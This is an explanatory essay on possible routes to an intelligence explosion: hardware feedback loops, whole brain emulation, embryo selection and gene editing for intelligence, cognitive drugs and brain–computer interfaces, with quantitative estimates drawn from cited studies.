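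The low thresholds depend on an assumption about how tasks combine. In the basic model, doubling the work done on 20% of the tasks always raises output by about 15%, however little human work goes into the rest. A millionfold increase in AI labour on those tasks would therefore raise output 16-fold. If production instead needed all the tasks in fixed proportions, finishing that 20% instantly would raise output by at most 25%. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, though fast enough automation could still overcome them.

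The six-year figure also omits these bottlenecks, and it deserves little weight as a forecast. In the model, as in the other growth models that Ord criticises, gains feed back continuously, with no minimum time for a cycle, but building a single fab could take more than half of the six years. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach the steep part of the curve. The model is more useful for showing that estimates of the software loop alone can understate the chance of an explosion. An r slightly below 1 in software research would not rule one out if AI were also improving chips.

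### A later start with more room

People who expect hardware to matter most in the long run often argue that its loops start later but have more room to grow. The estimates in the three-loop paper support the later start better than the extra room. On Earth, better chips and more factories could together multiply effective compute by about 10¹¹, compared with an estimated 10¹² for software. Hardware has much more room only if machines can also capture most of the sun's energy from space, which would add a factor of 10⁹.

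The software estimate is a guess. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn. Closing that gap accounts for five of software's twelve factors of ten. The other seven would require learning algorithms far more efficient than the human brain's, and the three researchers describe the uncertainty here as very wide. If algorithms cannot get much better than the brain, hardware has far more room to improve than software, even without energy from space.

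Hardware has the advantage that its growth depends less on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, as long as they have enough materials and energy. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, which is why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the production loop the best odds. They also suggest its cycles could eventually become very short, since fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, in about a day. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, let alone one that also makes advanced chips.

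The three loops could also take effect one after another. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then stalls. AI progress continues slowly while companies build better chips and more fabs, and accelerates again once AI research benefits from them. Whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms would control the first burst. The later growth would also depend on the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and eventually on those that could expand their mines, power plants and factories fastest.

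## Emulating human brains in software

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing intelligence by running a detailed model of a scanned brain, whereas the routes discussed so far all need somebody to invent a better AI. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, argues that this requires little understanding of intelligence. The builders need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If they get those right, the emulation should think, even if nobody can explain how.

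An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

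### From tissue to program

Ideally, the work begins with recordings of activity in the living brain's cells. After death, technicians preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across, so participants in the Oxford workshop thought the images would need to show details about five nanometres across.

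Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, and marks the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram. A program that loses track of a fibre between two slices may join it to the wrong cell, so people have to proofread the tracing.

Next, modellers specify how each part works, including whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target, how strongly it does so and how quickly the target reacts. Electron microscope images show little of this directly, so modellers infer it from cell shapes, other experiments and any recordings of the living brain.

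Finally, a computer runs the model. In a common, simple version, each neuron is represented by a number that rises when signals arrive and gradually falls between them. When the number passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sends signals along its connections and resets. The program repeats this for every neuron, many times per simulated second. The emulated brain also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect these to take a tiny fraction of the computing power.

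### How much detail is enough

No computer could track every atom in a brain, so emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a model can leave out the finer details and still reproduce the brain's behaviour. Programmers can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its circuits, because only the logic affects what it does. A turbulent fluid cannot be simplified in this way, because small eddies can change the whole flow. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, emulation may be impossible.

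The roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9.

| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Processing affordable for $1 million |
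|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within cells | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 8 | Proteins and the states of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |

These estimates are for one human brain running at normal speed. The earlier dates are extrapolated from supercomputers and the later ones from ordinary computers. The first date was too optimistic. Frontier, the first computer publicly known to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, did so in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

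Raw speed may also be the wrong thing to forecast, because Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on emulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the movement of data between chips. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip can do the calculations fast enough but has only 0.288 terabytes. The level of detail needed is still the larger uncertainty, since going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the computation by 10,000.

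### What researchers have mapped

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 in the whole body | The whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million in the brain | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion in the brain | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain |

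The worm's wiring diagram, published in 1986, took 15 years to produce. The fly connectome that the FlyWire project published in 2024 has more than 50 million synapses and took 33 person-years to proofread. A second team has since mapped the entire central nervous system of a male fly. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 neurons.

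Proofreading has been the main expense in mapping a brain's connections. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The essay argues that newer methods could map it in about five years for $100 million. Laboratories can now expand brain tissue to twenty times its size so that the fibres are visible under light microscopes. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins and leave much of the proofreading to AI.

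Nobody has yet shown that these methods work together on a whole mouse brain. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times as large, so even at the hoped-for cost per cubic millimetre, mapping one would cost about $300 billion.

### Behaviour from wiring

The best test so far of what wiring can predict is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues. It contains about 127,000 neurons of the simple kind described above. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which is the same throughout the model. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate the neuron that extends its feeding tube. The model then matched 91% of 164 experimental results, most of them about feeding and grooming. In some of the tests, the team silenced a neuron in the model and compared the outcome with that in real flies.

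In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who called it the first embodied whole brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, but that at the time of the announcement it had not released the part that connects the fly's brain to its body.

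Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the virtual fly's program turns events such as contact with food into currents in chosen sensory neurons, then reads a few output neurons. Two of these control turning, one controls forward speed and one extends the feeding tube. The brain model therefore gives broad commands, which other software turns into coordinated movements.

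Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a deliberately absurd experiment in which he and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained a separate neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the creature walked very realistically. This doesn't refute Eon's claim, since Eon did not announce a trained translator of this kind. But it does mean that a convincing video is not enough to establish the claim, and that tests like Shiu's, which silenced neurons, are much more informative.

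The male fly's connectome prompted many online demonstrations in September 2026, including one of a fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the projects whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it could play only the one track it had learned.

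### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome made with an electron microscope shows which neurons touch. It contains little about the chemicals they release, the receptors that detect those chemicals or the ion channels that determine how readily a cell fires. Shiu's model therefore had to use predicted neurotransmitters. It also left out gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and most of the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. All its neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas some neurons in a living fly fire without stimulation.

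The worm shows how much these omissions can matter. Researchers activated its neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm has only 300 neurons but more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one family of these chemicals. Forty years after the first worm connectome, models can reproduce zigzag crawling and a few other behaviours, but nobody has emulated the whole animal.

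A connectome also records the brain's wiring at only one moment. To learn, an emulation needs rules for how its synapses change with experience, and an emulated scientist who could not learn would be of little use. Shiu's results suggest that modellers can ignore many details in circuits that produce quick, fairly fixed responses, but are much weaker evidence about memory or reasoning.

Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of individual neurons in mammals to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then applying them to larger brains, which will work only if the same rules hold there.

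Neuroscientists expect the work to take a long time. *What are memories made of?*, a survey published in 2025, asked them when the first whole brain emulation would exist for each of three species. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that it would exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
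| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for human emulation is imprecise because the answer choices skipped from 2095 to 2125. It is still far later than the roadmap's estimate, which is that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. The roadmap's estimate depends largely on computing power, while most of the obstacles above are biological.

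### What a thousand copies could do

An emulated researcher would have several of the advantages that Yudkowsky listed for seed AI. A company could copy the researcher, run the copies faster and edit them. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year, even if nobody understood what made the original clever.

The first such emulation would probably require too much computation for this. Even at level 4, the thousand fast copies would need 10²³ operations per second, about as much as 100,000 Frontier supercomputers can perform. At level 5 they would need 10,000 times more. But the copies could work on reducing the computation they require. The two workshop participants who thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9 also thought that mature ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. By the roadmap's figures, going from level 8 to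 level 5 would let the same computers run 100,000 emulations instead of one. This larger group could then look for further reductions, until no more detail could be removed.

Experiments would also slow the copies down. If a fifth of a project consists of laboratory work or long computer runs that nobody can speed up, a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast finishes it only about five times as fast. The thousand copies would then do about 4,800 researcher-years of work in a year instead of 100,000. The copies would also start with the same training and blind spots.

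Editing is the only one of the three advantages that could make the copies more intelligent. Someone could strengthen one type of synapse in a copy, test the result and keep the change if it helped. But most changes made without understanding their effects would probably do harm, and every trial would be an experiment on something that might be a person. Copying and speed are more dependable because they could greatly accelerate research even if no copy became more intelligent than the original.

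### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about seed AI, has worked out the economic consequences of emulation in the most detail. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicted a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads, his term at the time for emulations. They would multiply quickly and wages would fall, but total wealth would rise. Because copying is fast and cheap, natural selection would favour emulations that valued life even when it was hard or short.

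Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* calls brain emulations "ems". An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times, so the supply of skilled workers would depend on how fast factories could make computers. Hanson thinks the world economy, which now takes about two decades to double, might then double every few weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, the economy would grow about 8,000-fold in a year.

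He supports this figure partly by extrapolating from earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry, but these jumps are a very small sample. The rate also requires factories, power plants and mines to multiply about as fast as the workers. Ems could plan a new chip factory very quickly, but building it would still take time because of physical processes such as concrete setting.

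The scenario also assumes that running an em will become cheaper than paying a person, that employers will be free to copy workers on a huge scale, and that ems will remain human enough for economists to predict their behaviour. A review at Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still found the book's social reasoning "not very rigorous".

### Whether AI would come first

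Hanson's most vulnerable assumption is that emulations will arrive before other forms of human-level AI. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, human-level AI would be two to four centuries away. The rate no longer describes the field, since Anthropic reports that AI now leads about a quarter of its research work.

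An older objection is that brain research would produce AI before it produced emulations. An emulation of a particular person needs nearly every part of the brain to work, with its memories intact, while an AI designer might need only one good idea from the brain. AI designers have borrowed such ideas before. The first artificial neural networks were simplified models of brain cells, and the layered design of the networks that later transformed image recognition came from studies of the visual cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves list AI among the uses of partial results and mention that AI might overtake emulation.

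In principle, a project could emulate a brain from an inventory of its parts, without explaining how the brain works or discovering anything useful to AI designers. But Sandberg and Bostrom concede that in practice the builders would need a broad understanding of how the parts work. If modellers understand neurons well before anyone can afford to scan and run a whole brain, AI designers will have years to use that knowledge. If scans and computers are ready first, emulation could follow soon after researchers work out the remaining biology.

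The roadmap identified computing power and scanning facilities as the most likely bottlenecks, which favours brain-inspired AI. Zanichelli and colleagues put more weight on missing data about how neurons function, which makes it somewhat more plausible that emulation would arrive suddenly.

Today's leading AI systems have advanced by training on text and computer-checked problems, with almost no help from connectomes. AI now helps connectome research more than the reverse, doing most of the tracing that made the fly map possible. Better AI could bring human emulation much sooner than 2125, but an intelligence explosion might already be under way when emulation arrives.

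## Raising human intelligence with genetics and drugs

Genetic and drug enhancement would improve biological brains, whereas emulation would run human minds on computers. In the proposed loop, researchers find a way to raise intelligence, some of the people it helps become researchers, and their greater intelligence lets them find a stronger method. The loop does not require anyone to build or copy a mind, and it starts with humans, who already do science.

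### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce (2012) gives the fullest account of this loop in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He describes humans as "organic robots" who will learn to rewrite their own source code, meaning their DNA. Parents could select or edit the genes of their children, who would grow up to design more intelligent children of their own. Pearce concedes that the gains would build up slowly, over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and says this would not be a "Biosingularity".

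He expects the explosion to come from adults who edit their own genes, which would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. They would start with single genes, move on to clusters and eventually change hundreds, using their improved brains and AI software to plan each new round. Most participants would not need to understand genetics in detail, because they could use editing kits with simple interfaces.

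The weak point of this version is testing. Pearce writes that proper trials of radical enhancements in long-lived humans would take decades, and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them. He therefore expects "biohackers" to experiment on themselves. But someone who changed several genes at once would have trouble telling which change had helped, or whether any had. The self-improving programs described earlier made progress because they could test a change within hours. Pearce hopes computer simulations will allow similarly fast tests of genetic changes. To predict how a new gene would affect someone's reasoning, a simulation would have to trace the gene's effects through the brain's growth and working, which researchers cannot yet do even for a worm.

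Pearce's main biological example is a 1999 experiment in which the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice learned better, but they were apparently also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with this change could add another one to dull the pain, though he admits that the number of factors to consider soon grows. The experiment is good evidence that changing a single gene can improve learning in a mammal. We can't infer much from it about editing adults, because these mice carried the extra copies from the start of life.

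### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Parents can already use a much more modest method, embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, lets the embryos grow for a few days, removes a few cells from each and reads their DNA. A computer then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents implant the embryo with the highest score. The procedure picks the best of the gene combinations the parents happened to produce, without changing any genes.

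The average gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = e(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among siblings, and e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. In the simplest genetic model, half of the variance in scores is between families and half is among siblings. If a score explains a share v of the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, s is 15 × √(v/2).

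| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Spread among siblings (s) | Gain, best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.2 points | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 19% | 4.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

The bottom row matches the best-known early estimate. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they simulated ten million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. No score could produce this gain in 2014, because geneticists had not yet identified most of the relevant variants.

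Five years later, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with a real score. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men to generate virtual embryos. Their score, based on data from about 235,000 other people, explained 4.3% of the variation in the men's test results. The average gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number from one cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The simple formula gives slightly higher figures, as the top row shows.

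The mathematics in the two papers therefore differs very little. The accuracy of the score accounts for a factor of about 3.4 in the 4.5-fold gap between 11.5 and 2.5 points, and the number of embryos accounts for the other 1.3. Improving either one has diminishing returns. The score must explain four times as much variation to double the gain, and the table shows that going from ten embryos to a thousand only slightly more than doubles it.

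How accurate scores can become is still disputed. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016–17, put the maximum gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points, assuming common variants explain at least a third of the variation in IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6 points even with the best possible score of this kind, which by the formula above corresponds to only 14% of the variation.

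Scores predict less accurately within families, which is one reason for caution. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by members of Karavani's team, explains that a score works partly by picking up a person's ancestry, or the genes of parents who also shape the child's home. Siblings have the same ancestry and parents, so neither helps to tell one embryo from another. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry.

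Individual results can also vary widely around a modest average gain. Karavani and colleagues consider a future score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ, used to choose among ten embryos from parents of average intelligence. The selected child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range is 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. The team also tested height scores on 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the top score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Height was the easier test, because its score explained more than five times as much variation as the existing score for IQ.

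Real clinics would do worse than any row of the table, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may not implant or may be miscarried. After allowing for such losses in two groups of IVF patients, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points with the best polygenic score available in 2016.

### Selection for intelligence on sale

Several American companies now score embryos, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*). Herasight's tests include one for IQ, according to Stein's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

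Nucleus makes the boldest claim, advertising a gain of 14 IQ points from Vitruvian, a set of models it launched in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, and falls to about 5 with only five embryos. These figures agree with the company's statement that its score explains 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings, so they match the middle row of the table.

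The claim depends mainly on whether the 19% figure is right. Nucleus checked its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Comparing siblings is the right method because it removes the family differences that inflate other results. But the company ran the comparison itself, all the siblings had European ancestry, and the figure includes an upward correction for the unreliability of the Biobank's short reasoning test. Such a correction is legitimate in principle, but the result depends on how unreliable the test is. The claimed 7 points also exceed the 6 that *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* gives as the maximum for any score based on common variants. An outside team could settle much of this by applying the score to siblings who had taken a full IQ test.

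Nobody can yet check the results in children born from selected embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* dates the first birth after selection on several polygenic traits to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is now about six.

A week before the Vitruvian launch, the advertising industry's own watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its IVF service could accurately identify which embryo would be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to Freedom Bunker. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening a "nascent and unproven technology" and concluded that clinics should not yet use it on patients.

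Neither body can ban the service. Embryo screening is legal in the United States, and Live Science printed a call for much tighter regulation. British law limits embryo testing to serious medical conditions, which rules out selection for intelligence in British clinics. American law is stricter about editing embryos than about screening them. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo.

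### Hundreds of embryos, repeated selection and editing

The number of eggs is the tightest limit on embryo selection, and doctors cannot safely collect many more from one woman. Researchers hope to make eggs from ordinary body cells, such as skin cells. They would turn these into stem cells, which can develop into many other kinds of cell, and then into eggs. A couple could then choose from hundreds of embryos.

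In 2016 a Japanese team reported healthy, fertile mice from eggs grown entirely in the laboratory. Work on human eggs is far behind. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a different method, which puts the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg, to make 82 human eggs that could be fertilised. Once fertilised, about 9% developed for six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. A clinic would need healthy embryos and years of evidence that children born this way were healthy.

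If scientists could make both eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could breed several generations in the laboratory without anyone being born. Carl Shulman first described the current form of this idea in 2009, according to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow discussed the same possibility in *In vitro eugenics* (2013). Shulman and Bostrom give four steps:

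1. Make a number of embryos, read their DNA and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Extract stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant the final embryos.

If every round added the 7 points that Nucleus claims for the best of ten embryos, five rounds would add 35 points in about two and a half years. Even if Nucleus is right, this total is probably too high, because each round of selection leaves less genetic variation for the next. A score based on today's population may also predict badly for embryos with combinations of genes that no living person has. The process would need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the final child might have little genetic connection to the people who raised it. Shulman and Bostrom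 expected this to put many parents off.

Editing embryos would avoid the need to search for a lucky combination of genetic variants. According to *embryo editing*, changing the most influential variant in a 2015 study would add about half an IQ point, roughly as much as a whole cycle of embryo selection after the usual losses. Edits can be combined, but adding 15 points would take at least 30 of them at half a point each, and most known variants have smaller effects.

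Polygenic scores don't show which variants to edit. A variant may predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it along with a neighbouring one that affects the brain. Embryo selection still works in this case, because an embryo with the first variant usually has the second as well, but editing the first variant alone would not raise intelligence. Each additional edit also adds to the risk of damaging the DNA elsewhere.

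In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment targeted one gene and did not establish that editing embryos is safe. Gene editing in patients has made more progress, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. They cannot do this with the billions of neurons in a brain, and many of the genes that affect intelligence may have their effect while the brain is developing. Pearce's self-editing adults would have to overcome both problems.

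The table lists the estimates from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, with standard deviations converted to IQ points. These estimates are speculative and about ten years old.

| Method | Possible gain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos | Never more than about 7 points | More eggs and better scores |
| Choosing among hundreds | 15–30 points in practice | A safe way to make human eggs in quantity |
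| Repeated selection | Many times 15 points | Reliable control of the whole cycle from stem cell to embryo |
| Editing | No known limit | Knowledge of which variants matter, and many safe edits at once |
| Writing a whole genome chemically | The largest possible | A cheap and accurate method (about $1 billion per genome at the time) |

### What drugs can do

Drugs have small effects on cognition in healthy adults, although they act within hours and so would seem to be the fastest way to start the loop. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled experiments in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020). Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved it by 0.21, and dextroamphetamine had no clear overall effect. On an IQ scale, the first two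 results would be about 2 and 3 points, but most of the experiments measured attention, memory or self-control after one dose, not general intelligence.

Even these gains may not carry over to difficult work. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers the same three drugs or a placebo and asked them to fill a virtual knapsack with the most valuable set of items. People on a drug generally put in more effort but made worse choices.

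Pearce's more basic objection is that a drug's benefits wear off and do not accumulate. A scientist who takes a pill today will be no better able to invent a stronger one tomorrow, except through whatever extra work the pill made possible.

### Would the gains feed on themselves?

Methods that work on embryos are slow because a child born today will need 25 years or more to become a productive scientist. Repeated embryo selection shortens the time between genetic generations, but it barely shortens the time between generations of researchers, who must still grow up and train. Five rounds of selection followed by those 25 years take 27.5 years, so if the first project started in 2030, only two groups of enhanced researchers would be productive by 2100. Testing adds to the delay, because however clever the researchers are, they can't find out how a genetic change affects adult intelligence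 until the first children with that change have grown up.

With so few cycles, the gain from each one would have to be enormous, but Hanson has argued that the gains will shrink, because people will use up the easy ways of raising human intelligence first and further improvements will be increasingly hard to find. Iodised salt, for example, prevents the mental impairment that severe iodine deficiency causes before birth, but once a population gets enough iodine, adding more does nothing.

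Embryo selection has the same problem, and the earlier table gives an idea of its size. If brilliant researchers raised the share of variation that the polygenic score explains from 19% to 50%, the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would rise from 7.1 points to 11.5. If they also raised the number of embryos to a thousand, the gain would reach 24.3 points, more than triple the original, but they would then have little left to improve. Repeated selection goes further, though only until it has collected the useful variants that the original donors carried. After that, enhancers would need to design new variants, which would require understanding how genes build an intelligent brain. Better scientists might work this out, and Hanson's argument doesn't rule it out, but it is a much harder problem than the one that polygenic scores solve.

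Trade-offs could also reduce the gains. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ goes along with higher risks of anorexia and autism. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* claims that variants that raise intelligence tend to lower the risk of disease in general. Both can be true, since anorexia and autism could be exceptions to the overall tendency. Parents could use health scores alongside the intelligence score, but the gain in each would be smaller. The risk of trade-offs is greater with repeated selection and heavy editing, which would take people well outside the range where these relationships have been measured.

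The best reply to these objections is that enhancement could matter a great deal without any loop. Bostrom imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved everyone's mental performance by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in a single person, but if ten million scientists took it, the effect on research would be about the same as adding 100,000 scientists. Equating slightly better thinking with more people may understate or overstate its value, but any small improvement could still have a large total effect if it spread widely.

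Small shifts in an average also have large effects at the extremes. In an ordinary group of 100,000 children, about 135 would have an IQ above 145. If the spread stayed the same, the number would rise to about 565 if selection raised the group's average by 7 points, and to almost 16,000 if a stronger method raised it by 30. Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, makes a similar argument to parents when he talks of a child with three times the usual chance of admission to MIT. By the same calculation, a gain of about 5 points would triple a child's chance of having an IQ above 145.

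A few thousand additional scientists of that ability could speed up research in many fields. The number the method would produce is less certain, because most people with very high IQs do not become outstanding scientists, and the calculation assumes the claimed gains are accurate. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger effects if it continued for several generations or if scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Children selected for intelligence in 2026 will not turn 25 until about 2052.

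## Brain–computer interfaces, networks and organisations

Two other routes could affect research sooner than embryo selection, which has no effect until a generation has grown up, because adult scientists can use a better tool as soon as it is available. One route connects a brain to a computer, and the other connects many minds, human or artificial, into a group that can do more than any of its members.

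### Computers as aids to thought

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his thinking time preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and doing calculations. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that computers take over this routine work while people set goals and judge results. He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its work in the end.

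Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory Hanson used as a test case, added a feedback loop. His report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treats a person's ability as the product of a system including language, tools, methods and training. People's present tools limit how well they can handle information, which limits the tools they can invent next.

Vinge called this approach "intelligence amplification" and thought it would be much easier than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. In 1993 he guessed that someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could get a top score on any written intelligence test. But that person is no more intelligent than before and would lose the advantage without the computer.

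In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that microscopic robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels in the 2030s and link its outer layer to computers in the cloud. By 2045, he writes, people who merge with AI will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. Nobody has built such robots, so the current evidence on connecting brains to computers comes from electrodes.

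### What an implant records and sends

A typical speech implant works in four steps:

1. The user tries to speak, and electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement pick up tiny voltage changes. Fine needles can detect single neurons firing, while sheets on the surface detect the combined activity of many thousands.
2. A processor measures the activity at each electrode many times a second.
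3. A neural network, trained on the user's earlier attempts, estimates which speech sounds the user is trying to make.
4. A language model picks the most likely sequence of words.

The implant therefore decodes attempted movements of the mouth and throat, not ideas. Other implants send signals into the nervous system. A cochlear implant, for example, turns sound into pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve.

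The table compares published results with ordinary ways of producing words. Teams at Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the University of California, Davis ran the speech trials. The figures for healthy people are rough averages.

| Method | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | |
| Typing on a full keyboard | about 50 | |
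| Typing on a phone | about 36 | |
| Implant, imagined handwriting (Stanford, 2021) | about 18 | |
| Implant, attempted speech (Stanford, 2023) | 62 | 24% |
| Implant, attempted speech (UCSF, 2023) | 78 | 25% |
| Implant, attempted speech (Davis, 2024) | about 32 | 2.5% |

Everyone in these trials had lost speech or movement, and these speeds can transform the life of someone who cannot speak. A healthy person would gain nothing from them, because even the fastest implant in the table is half as fast as talking and gets one word in four wrong.

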